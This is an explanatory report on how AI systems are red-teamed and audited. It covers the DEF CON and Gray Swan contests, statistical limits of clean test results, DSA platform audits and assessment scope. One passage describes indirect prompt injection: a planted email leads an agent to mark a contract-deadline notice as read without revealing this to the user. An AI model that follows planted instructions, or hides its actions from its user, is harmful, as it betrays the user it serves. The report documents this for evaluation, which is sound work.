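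The organisers recruited openly but set the questions in advance, so the event was better at showing how models failed in 21 known ways than at finding new ones. Contestants also held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 191 about overcorrection, so a low count of failures on overcorrection might just mean that few people tried.

The event was also only partly independent. The final report described its analysis as independent, but its authors included employees of Google and Cohere, two of the companies that had supplied models, and the organisers sent it to their corporate, government and civil-society partners for review before publication. The report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), explains that the data did not identify which company had supplied each response. Some companies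 had provided research models with little safety training, while others had provided systems with extra layers of protection. A customer therefore could not use the report to decide which model was safer.

### A contest on AI agents

Later contests tested AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as answering email or changing code. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that Gray Swan held with $40,000 in prizes. The contest tested attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent messages, and a malicious email leads it to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read. To succeed, an attack normally had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign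 of it in the agent's reply to the user.

In a large red-teaming competition, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack AI agents, without knowing which company's model they were attacking. The competition covered 13 models and 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model graded its reply. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which have since had successors. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, stressed in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants found at least one successful attack on every model. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running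 out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which is more than a real attacker would usually know. But a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and a criminal group with more skill and a larger reward might do better than the average contestant. The rates are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting attacks.

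OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped to design the scenarios, and AI companies helped to sponsor the contest. The model with the lowest rate came from a company whose employees were among the authors, and the one with the highest came from a company with no employees among them. Hiding the models' names made it hard for participants to favour any company, but the companies could still have influenced the choice of scenarios. The results name each model, which makes them more useful to customers than the DEF CON results.

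### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to cheat the hiring program and all of them fail. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 attempts and no successes, the upper bound on *p* is 1%. If 40,000 people tried to cheat in the same ways as the testers, up to 400 successes would be compatible with the test result. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 attempts with no successes.

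Short tests can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. A model that fails in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate in the agent contest, has about a 61% chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without a failure.

The bound also relies on conditions that red teaming rarely meets. The trials must be independent, but 300 slightly altered copies of one application are not, because whatever stops the first will probably stop the rest. The grader must notice every successful attempt. The attempts must also resemble those the program will face in use. If the testers were office staff with an hour to spare, the 1% applies to people like them, not to an agency paid to get clients past hiring software. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. After an open search for unforeseen harms, it may be impossible to calculate a bound, because nobody defined which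 failure to count.

Real adversaries can also adapt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse or sell the method. In the 2025 agent contest, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and the organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and that most models did so in nearly all scenarios with ten. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures exaggerate what a beginner could do, but a real attacker can also copy what worked for others. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer adaptive attacks have easily overcome defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

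### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They examined six exercises, including the one at DEF CON and tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The exercises differed in their aims, testers and methods, and only three led to specific published examples of harmful behaviour. All six uncovered problems, but none led to a model being withheld, and outsiders often could not tell whether the company had fixed the problems. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times but did not settle which risks the testing should cover or who besides the developers should take part.

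The lack of cancelled releases is weak evidence on its own. Some companies may have fixed the problems in time, and a company that abandons a model has little reason to publish a report about it. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledge that, in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They criticise what people claim for the practice, and their criticism applies most clearly when a company or a law mentions red teaming without specifying the threat, the testers or the consequences.

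Some organisers have since defined their exercises more precisely. For the 2024 DEF CON event, AI Village announced that participants would have to show a statistical tendency towards bad behaviour in a model, because a company can dismiss a single example as a fluke. The company would accept or reject each report, independent experts would help settle disputes, and the organisers would publish all the data. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the event was more procedural than its predecessor but that questions about method remained. The agent contest had an explicit threat description and written criteria for success, which answer several of the questions Feffer and colleagues wanted organisers to ask.

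Formal standards have moved more slowly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, registered as a project in April 2025, is meant to guide the planning, conduct and reporting of red teaming for all types of AI system. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a project, not a published standard. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which exists in draft, covers quality assessment of text-generating systems, including by red teaming. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues, including Feffer, still found that AI red teaming lacked formal procedures and realistic imitation of adversaries. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticised the field's narrow focus on technical flaws in models, which leaves out much of what can go wrong when people use them.

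The criticism that red teaming is theatre is therefore now somewhat weaker for well-specified tests of a known safeguard, because outsiders can interpret and compare the results. It remains strong where nobody has to act on the findings, since guidance on method cannot require anyone to act. The hiring software firm could follow every recommended step, learn that applicants can easily cheat its program, and still sell it to the retailer.

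## How audits are carried out

Unlike red teamers, who can stop once they have a list of failures, auditors have to conclude whether a system or organisation meets a requirement, because other people will act on that conclusion. An audit therefore has four parts: criteria, evidence, an assessor who is accountable for the conclusion, and readers who rely on it.

Suppose the retailer asks for an audit of whether applicants' names affect the hiring program's scores. "Changing the name on an application does not change the score by more than one point" is a better criterion than "The program treats all names fairly," because two competent auditors could more easily disagree about whether the program met the second. The evidence might consist of score logs, the code that removes names, and a new test on a few hundred altered applications. The auditor signs the report and risks a lawsuit, or at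 least a damaged reputation, if the conclusion is careless. The retailer's board, which has seen none of the evidence, relies on the conclusion when it renews the contract.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, whereas an impact assessment can end in an open list of risks. The auditor must also decide how large an error has to be before it affects that determination, a question known as materiality. A two-point drop for every applicant with a Nigerian name matters to the board, while a two-point change in one score because of a typing error probably does not.

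### Outputs, processes and claims

Auditors can examine what a system does, how its owners manage it, or whether the owners' statements about it are true.

In an audit of outputs, the auditor might submit a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the scores. This gives direct evidence about the version tested, but the result may not hold after the next update. In an audit of management processes, the auditor would instead ask who approves a new version, whether anyone tests it for bias first, and what happens to complaints. This could reveal that the developer releases updates without testing them, which comparing scores would not show, but a developer can have excellent procedures and still sell a bad program.

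In an attestation, the company's managers make a written claim and the auditor gives an opinion on it. The 2025 audit report on Google Play (Google, 2025) opens with a report by the managers of Google's Irish subsidiary on the app store's compliance with EU law. An attestation makes clear who is responsible for the claim. It also lets the company choose the wording, unless a law or standard sets what it has to claim.

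### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, sets out the best-known procedure for auditing an AI system from inside a company. A dedicated team of employees audits a product against the company's announced ethical principles before launch. The paper illustrates the stages of the audit with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants software to screen reports of child abuse.

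The stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. During scoping, the auditors study what the product is for, look at similar products and confirm which principles apply, but do little work on the software itself. They also write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, so in this procedure an impact assessment is one document within an audit.

During mapping, the auditors establish who built each part of the product and how the parts fit together. They interview engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. The photo booth might not respond to people with autism or people from cultures where it is not customary to smile for a formal portrait. A false alarm from the screening software could lead to a family being separated, and a missed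 case could lead to a child's death.

The auditors then collect the documents, or artifacts, that the engineers should have produced. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes where the data came from and what they contain. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, which gives the auditors a reason to test the system on older faces. If documents are missing, the auditors may require the engineers to write them, or may write them themselves. Writing them is practical, but the auditors then supply some of the evidence they will judge.

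In the testing stage the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list, much as a red team would. They rate each risk as high, medium or low by combining the failure's likelihood, estimated from the tests, with the severity they assigned earlier. In the reflection stage they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers and write a summary report. The auditors also compile a history of the design decisions, an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices, so that others can later trace who decided what. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and ask customers' permission before switching it on, and might cancel the screening software.

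Both clients are fictional, so the paper shows how the documents fit together but not that a real company would cancel a profitable product. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit and that an audit could become reputation management. They do not specify how close the error rates for different groups must be.

### An external audit against published criteria

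Lam and colleagues designed the criterion audit for outsiders who check compliance with a law or standard. The criteria must be public, the auditors trained and accredited, and at least some of the results published. The auditor must either have no contract with the company or, if the company pays for the audit, work under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

An audit of the hiring program would begin with interviews or a questionnaire about what the program does and whether the developer has tested it for bias. The developer would then submit documents to show that it meets each criterion, such as test results, a risk assessment and the job description of whoever is responsible for addressing bias. The auditor would form a preliminary opinion, ask for whatever was missing, and then check that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching the developer's staff repeat a calculation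 or by reading the messages in which managers approved a change. After giving the developer a chance to correct factual errors, the auditor would publish a report that states whether the program met each criterion, what the audit left out, and the overall result. Finally, the program would receive a certificate recording whether it passed.

In their audit criteria for New York City's law on hiring software, Lam and colleagues include governance and risk assessment as well as statistics, because they think a calculation is hard to trust without its context. Suppose the developer notes in its risk assessment that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor should ask whether reaching the first page counts as a success in the bias statistics. If only passing the cut-off counts, the results could look equal for men and women even if women are concentrated on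 the later pages.

In this procedure the auditor mostly checks tests that the company has performed. Lam and colleagues defend the arrangement partly because it is cheaper and partly because auditors who run their own tests would be judging their own work. The second argument is weaker than it looks because the arrangement avoids that conflict of interest by letting the company, which has the most to lose, choose the data, measures and tests. An auditor can confirm that the company correctly calculated a difference of 2% between women and men without establishing that it used a fair sample of applicants. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing by auditors may protect better against rubber-stamping, and their framework allows it.

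The six researchers all work for BABL AI, a company that sells audits of this kind. They also say that little stops an auditor from making its audits easy to pass, so a company can look for the most lenient auditor, a practice that accountants call opinion shopping. The researchers add that an auditor that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business. They have a commercial interest in wider use of audits, which they disclose, but they also have experience of the market they criticize.

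### Certifying a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable companion to the standard on impact assessments, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. It supports an audit of processes alone, in which a certifier examines whether the organisation has such a system and follows it, not how well a particular product works.

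A certificate is of little use if the certifier is incompetent or rushed. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), therefore adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to ISO, its topics include conflicts of interest, staff competence, the scope of a certificate, checks between certifications, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), links the detailed criteria for staff competence to the newness of the market. A binding annex covers the length of audits, since without such a rule a certifier could undercut its rivals by doing shorter audits with fewer staff.

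The IEC (2025), the standards body that issues the document jointly with ISO, classes certification as a third-party activity, although the certifier normally works under contract to the organisation it certifies.

### Calculating audit risk

Auditors seldom check everything, so they can miss a problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of very large online platforms, defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor reaches an incorrect conclusion. It has three components. Inherent risk is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the nature of the service, its context and the obligation itself. Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch an error. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor fails to notice it. Financial auditors conventionally multiply the three:

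audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that software like the hiring program would develop a serious fault if nobody checked it, and a probability of 0.5 that the developer's checks would miss the fault. The probability that a fault is present when the auditor arrives is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 0.05, detection risk must not exceed

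0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125

The audit must therefore have at least an 87.5% chance of finding a fault that is there. This determines how much the auditor has to test. Say that the fault in question garbles 2% of applications, and that the auditor will recognise a garbled one. The probability that *n* randomly chosen applications are all sound is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 0.125 when *n* reaches 103. The answer depends heavily on the auditor's opinion of the developer's checks:

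| Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Applications to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (excellent checks) | 0.625 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 103 |
| 1.0 (no useful checks) | 0.0625 | 138 |

An audit risk of 0.05 is the probability that the program has a fault and the auditor misses it. This target is also easy to misread as the probability of a fault after a clean report, which is what the retailer wants to know. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, a clean report has a probability of 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65, so the probability of a fault after a clean report is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or nearly 8%.

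For AI, these numbers are hard to justify. Accountants have examined many similar companies for decades, but nobody has a comparable record of how often hiring programs contain serious faults. An auditor could defend an inherent risk of 0.4 about as well as 0.8, and the lower figure would cut the sample from 103 applications to 69. Companies' controls over AI are also new. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), no very large platform's controls over its recommender systems, which select what users see, were mature enough for auditors to rely on them alone.

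An auditor who estimates inherent and control risk separately may overlook causes they share. A developer that has never thought about two-column CVs is more likely to build a system that garbles them and less likely to test for the problem. The auditor should therefore estimate how often the checks fail when a fault exists, which may be much more than half the time.

Another difficulty with detection risk is that the sample size is valid only if the auditor can recognise a failure in a single record. An auditor can spot a garbled CV this way, but not a ranking system that gradually makes political debate more hostile, since no individual post need be at fault. Recommender systems also show different things to different people and change often. The European Commission tells auditors to take account of this, for example by sampling from the separate groups of users that personalisation creates.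 The formula is still a good reminder that weak controls call for more testing, but the reliability of a figure such as 0.125 depends on the guesses used to calculate it.

### The rules for very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines used by at least 45 million people in the EU (about a tenth of the population) each month. Many of these services rely on AI to rank posts, remove illegal material and choose advertisements. Article 37 requires each one to undergo an independent audit at least once a year.

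The law sets the scope of an audit, so a platform cannot ask its auditor to skip an awkward subject. Auditors must cover all the duties in one chapter of the Act, which include giving users a way to report illegal content and reducing "systemic risks" such as threats to fundamental rights, public health and civic debate. They must also cover any commitments the platform has made under official codes of conduct.

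The platform chooses the auditor, but under the European Commission's rules it must first check the auditor's independence and expertise. The auditor may not have sold the platform related services, such as compliance advice or the development of its moderation software, but the firm that audits the platform's accounts is eligible. The platform must give the auditor access to data, documents, staff, premises and test environments, and must not influence the auditor's methods or conclusions. The contract between them becomes an annex to the audit report.

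For each duty, the auditor must reach one of three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complies but could improve something. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", which the Commission defines as high but not absolute confidence, based on sufficient evidence. AI Assurance Levels, proposed for audits of the most advanced AI developers, would divide confidence into four grades. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which is normally negative if any conclusion is negative.

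### Benchmarks from the platforms

Many duties in the Act depend on vague words. Platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" manner and suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Someone has to define these words before an auditor can check compliance, and in the first round of audits the platform often did.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the accounting firm EY typically copied the text of the law into its report on Facebook as the audit criterion and added management's own definition where one existed. For example, Facebook defined "timely" as 72 hours. It counted someone as a frequent offender after seven violations in a year and then blocked them for 24 hours. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

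The Act requires large platforms to offer users the option of recommendations that are not based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save this choice, so users had to keep making it. EY did not mention the problem, although anyone using the platforms on a phone could have found it.

Holznagel blames the auditors more than the rules. He reads the rules as letting auditors use a platform's measures, such as hours taken to answer a complaint, but requiring them to interpret the law themselves. Otherwise they would be assessing compliance with the platform's version of the law. This is a sensible view of what an audit should be, but the rules support it less than Holznagel suggests. The European Commission states that auditors should base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks, and that if a platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has reservations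 about them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". A cautious auditor could reasonably read this as permission to pass a platform whose benchmarks are too lenient.

Auditors were similarly cautious about algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. EY checked that YouTube's public description of its recommender system matched the documentation and code, but the audit does not show whether the system promoted harmful videos.

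### What successive rounds found

Platforms published the first reports in late 2024 and the next round a year later. KPMG compared the results:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Platforms and search engines with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

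A single failure is usually enough to make the overall opinion negative, which is the only reason the last row looks alarming. The most common failure in 2025 concerned the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported, and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on this duty, up from 15%. They no longer gave any platform a negative conclusion on the duties to explain recommender systems and offer an option without profiling.

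Auditors reached positive conclusions most often on the duties that were easiest to check. In 2025, 87% of platforms received a positive conclusion on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments, compared with 32% on identifying and assessing the risks and 30% on reducing them. Most of the rest received comments or no conclusion. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process for assessing risks. Three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, rather than judging whether a particular feature should have had one.

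The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. KPMG is one of the auditors and has an interest in showing that audits work. The percentages also leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, including some of the most contested. KPMG's method may also exaggerate the change at Wikipedia, which had no negative conclusions in 2024 and the highest share of any platform in 2025. Wikipedia's auditor, the same in both years, gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article.

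### Withheld conclusions and a change of auditor

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. All three belong to the European Contact Group, an accounting industry body. The group advised auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform's compliance with it. EY therefore gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, including those on systemic risks and the protection of children.

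The auditors argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this in the Act, and notes that EY acknowledged Facebook's full cooperation. The same argument would also apply to any other duty, since a regulator or journalist might always hold unseen evidence. Albert suspects that the firms feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Whatever the reason, readers learned least about the subjects on which a regulator had already found cause for concern.

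FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter) and does not follow the group's advice, reached conclusions despite an open investigation. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had counted this policy only as a safeguard, without considering that it might also create risks.

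X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating, and KPMG counted no negative conclusions on individual duties for X in that round. Some of the apparent improvement across the industry may therefore come from a change of auditor rather than better conduct. The switch does not prove that X was shopping for a better opinion, because changing auditors is legal and can protect independence. But X could have foreseen BDO's approach from the group's published advice.

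### The third round

Platforms began publishing their third set of reports in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that some had not appeared by 1 December, so it is too early to compare the totals with earlier rounds.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children. They are not binding, but they give auditors an outside benchmark to compare with a platform's preferred definition. Under the guidelines, for example, a user's own statement of age is no longer sufficient. Most companies now compare their practices with them. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and found the company non-compliant on protecting children for the second year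 running.

In August 2026 the Commission added the chatbot ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies a company, so around December 2026 for ChatGPT, and the audit must be complete within a year of that start. Under the Commission's rules, auditors of applications built on large language models are to examine the company's controls first and then choose tests based on how strong those controls are. ChatGPT's auditor will therefore have to make a judgement about control risk, which is hard to support with numbers.

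### What auditors lacked

Even a willing auditor needs suitable tools. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and surveyed 390 auditing tools, such as software for measuring a model's performance. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but these often failed to help auditors hold anyone to account. Auditors needed more help with discovering harms and using their findings to press for change. For the hiring program, an auditor could easily find software to compare the scores of women and men, but would have more difficulty finding a tool that collects rejected applicants' experiences and reveals that the problem is career gaps.

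Since then, the main advances have been in rules and access to information. ISO/IEC 42006 gives certifiers common requirements. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes rules the Commission adopted in July 2025 that let approved researchers obtain unpublished data from very large platforms. The data could help them find harms that the platforms' own risk assessments miss. Scott and Jahangir's publication, Tech Policy Press, has built a public library where people can use an AI assistant to search the platforms' risk assessments and audit reports and find the relevant page. The search matches exact words, so it can miss a passage that describes the same problem in different words.

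These changes mostly help people who study very large platforms. A researcher who suspects that the hiring program penalises career gaps has no right under the DSA to the developer's data, and the retailer's applicants have no similar collection of audit reports to search.

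## Scope, or what an assessment asks and examines

Anyone who commissions an assessment has to decide how broad a question to ask and what the assessor will examine to answer it. These decisions are separate, so an assessor could ask a broad question about one component, such as what might go wrong when the hiring program extracts text from a CV, or a narrow question about a whole company, such as whether it keeps the technical records that the law requires.

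### From an open search to a single number

In an exploratory assessment, the broadest of Bogen's four bands, the assessor starts from known risks but can also look for others. A team studying the hiring program might spend a month interviewing applicants and recruiters, watching people fill in the web form and reading complaints. The team might learn that people who took a year off for cancer treatment keep getting rejected. It might also learn something nobody had thought to ask about, such as careers advisers telling every client to copy the same phrases into their CVs. It probably could not say how often either happens.

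Social scientists did something similar when a hospital introduced an AI system. They worked with the system's developers to study its human and technical effects without a fixed list of questions, and found that nurses played an important part in interpreting its recommendations and passing them on. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed this. Bogen considers open searches most useful for new or general-purpose technology, and for subjects on which experts settled too early on one way of measuring harm. However, an organisation that runs its own search can avoid the topics most likely to embarrass it, then cite the search as proof of diligence.

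A structured assessment follows a list of possible harms. The team might take the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and ask how the hiring program affects each one. Under privacy, they might discover that the developer keeps rejected applications for ten years, which no interviewee had mentioned because no applicant knew. They would be less likely to notice the careers advisers, whose advice does not obviously fall under any right. The 2023 DEF CON exercise was also structured, with 21 set challenges. A shared list makes it easier to compare organisations and to criticise one that left out an important subject. But the list seldom specifies how to study each subject, so two teams could both complete the entry on discrimination even if one did six months of fieldwork and the other made one phone call.

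In a focused assessment, the team investigates one harm in depth, usually with several methods. To study career gaps, they could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a missing year, look for the same pattern in the training data, and ask recruiters whether they ever overrule a low score. They would probably learn whether the program penalises gaps, where the penalty came from and whom it affects, but not how long the developer keeps applications. Academics and campaigners took this approach to the tools that American courts use to assess defendants before trial, starting with statistics and then examining the many ways the tools contributed to unfair treatment. Because there is no standard method for this work, a company can skip an awkward part of the problem and still claim to have investigated it.

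A specific assessment applies one defined metric, benchmark or requirement. In US employment cases, people commonly compare the rates at which an employer selects different groups. If 40% of women and 50% of men pass the hiring program's cut-off, the ratio is

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

which just meets the customary threshold of 80%. New York City's law on hiring software also relies on a ratio. Anyone with the records can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer. However, the penalty for career gaps would affect the ratio only if it fell more heavily on one sex.

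The boundaries between the bands are loose. Bogen classes the conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act as focused, but a check on one of its requirements, such as record-keeping, as specific. The order in which assessors use the bands matters more than the labels. After the interviews, the team would know to compare the pass rates of people with and without career gaps, which a team that began with the ratio for women and men would have had no reason to do. Bogen therefore recommends using broad inquiries to choose what to measure, and continuing them after the measuring has begun.

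### The argument for asking a narrow question

Supporters of narrow audits argue that a defined metric gives comparable results, that comparable results prompt people to act, and that narrow audits therefore change how companies behave.

The claim about comparability is largely right for software like the hiring program. The retailer can compare a ratio of 0.72 with the threshold, last year's ratio or a rival product's, and the data already exist because the program has scored real applicants. The claim is weaker for an unreleased general-purpose model, because somebody first has to write test questions and grade the answers. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers considerably, and the developer may have trained the model on the test questions, deliberately or not. Two models' scores for offensive language may therefore look comparable when they are not, and Bogen notes that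 a number does not guarantee a sound method.

*Gender Shades* is the best-known evidence that comparable results prompt action. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classified gender from photographs. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and calculated error rates by gender and skin tone. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

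In a follow-up audit published in 2019, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%. According to Bogen, the researchers credit using a defined metric with motivating the improvements.

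The difference between the companies the study named and the two it did not suggests that publicity had an effect, but does not prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products in the original round, and they may have been improving too. The metric was also only one part of what happened. Outsiders chose it, published the results by company and attracted wide attention, and the companies could respond by improving their products. The hiring software firm might react differently to a similar finding about career gaps if its customers were content to reject people with them.

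A legal duty can put pressure on a company when embarrassment does not. The US Department of Justice accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing advertisements. Their 2022 settlement set metrics for the delivery system and required Meta to hire an outside reviewer to check its quarterly reports against those metrics. These terms were much easier to enforce than a promise to deliver advertisements fairly would have been.

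The argument also assumes that the harm shrinks when the number improves, though its supporters often leave this out. *Gender Shades* shows that this assumption does not always hold. The concerns behind the paper extended to wider harms of facial analysis, and lower error rates do not settle whether a government should use such software on its citizens.

### How a metric can miss the harm

Before measuring a harm, an assessor has to translate it into something countable, and the translation can lose what mattered. Suppose the retailer uses the hiring program both for shop-floor jobs and for managers' posts:

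| Posts | Women who passed | Men who passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop floor | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Managers | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.33 |
| All posts together | 510 of 1,100 (46.4%) | 530 of 1,100 (48.2%) | 0.96 |

An auditor who combines the posts can correctly report a ratio of 0.96, far above the threshold, even though a woman who applies to be a manager has a third of a man's chance of passing. Whoever defined the metric this way kept the difference among managers out of the result.

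A company can also exploit such a definition. If its combined ratio were 0.75, the retailer could raise it by lowering the cut-off for shop-floor jobs until nearly everyone passed, leaving recruiters to reject most of them later. The ratio would improve, but nothing would change for women who want to be managers or for anyone with a career gap. Bogen warns that optimising for a metric can make it lose its meaning and distract companies from the cause of the problem. The threshold may not be meaningful either. A company may be sued over a ratio of 0.79 and publicise one of 0.81, although the two differ little.

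A company has even more room to manipulate an assessment that asks a broad question, since it can choose whom to interview and which complaints to pursue. With a published metric, critics can see that the auditor combined all the posts into one ratio and can demand separate figures. Bogen recommends reviewing thresholds regularly and involving the affected communities in the choice of metrics. Applicants for managers' posts, for example, would have had good reason to object to the combined ratio.

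People who agree on the harm and broadly on the metric may still disagree about the method. The law firm Relman Colfax was the outside fair lending monitor for Upstart, a lending company. One question was whether Upstart could use a model that was as accurate as its existing one but had less disparate impact, meaning a smaller gap in outcomes between groups. The monitor and the company reached an impasse over what they called "the appropriate and legally required methodology" for answering it. Bogen traces the disagreement to how the measurements should account for statistical uncertainty.

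A hypothetical choice between two versions of the hiring program shows why such a technical point can decide the outcome. Say that the current model recognises 80% of the applicants who would make good employees, and an alternative that passes more women recognises 79%. The developer has tested each model on a separate sample of 1,000 such people. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two rates is about

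1.96 × √(2 × 0.795 × 0.205 ÷ 1,000) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, so the observed difference of one point could easily be chance. Someone who thinks the developer should adopt the fairer model unless it is demonstrably worse would switch. Someone who thinks the developer may keep its model until the alternative is demonstrably as good would not. Both would be reading the same figures correctly. With 100,000 people in each sample, the margin would fall to 0.35 points and the loss of accuracy would be clear, but they could still disagree about whether one point is too much to pay.

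Narrowing a question therefore does not always settle it. The parties should agree before the test on what counts as equally accurate and who bears the burden of proof, or a court or regulator should decide for them. Otherwise, once the results are in, each side has a reason to prefer the method that favours it.

### Mistaking a part for the whole

An assessor can choose a good question and still examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues identify four forms of abstraction error, which means judging the whole from one part, at companies that build the most advanced AI. Most of these forms have an equivalent in the hiring program.

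An auditor may examine only an AI developer's main public product, find it well controlled and never learn of a riskier version. Developers usually maintain many versions of their models, including research versions, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. The hiring software firm, for example, might submit its standard program for audit while a large customer uses a version trained on that customer's own past decisions.

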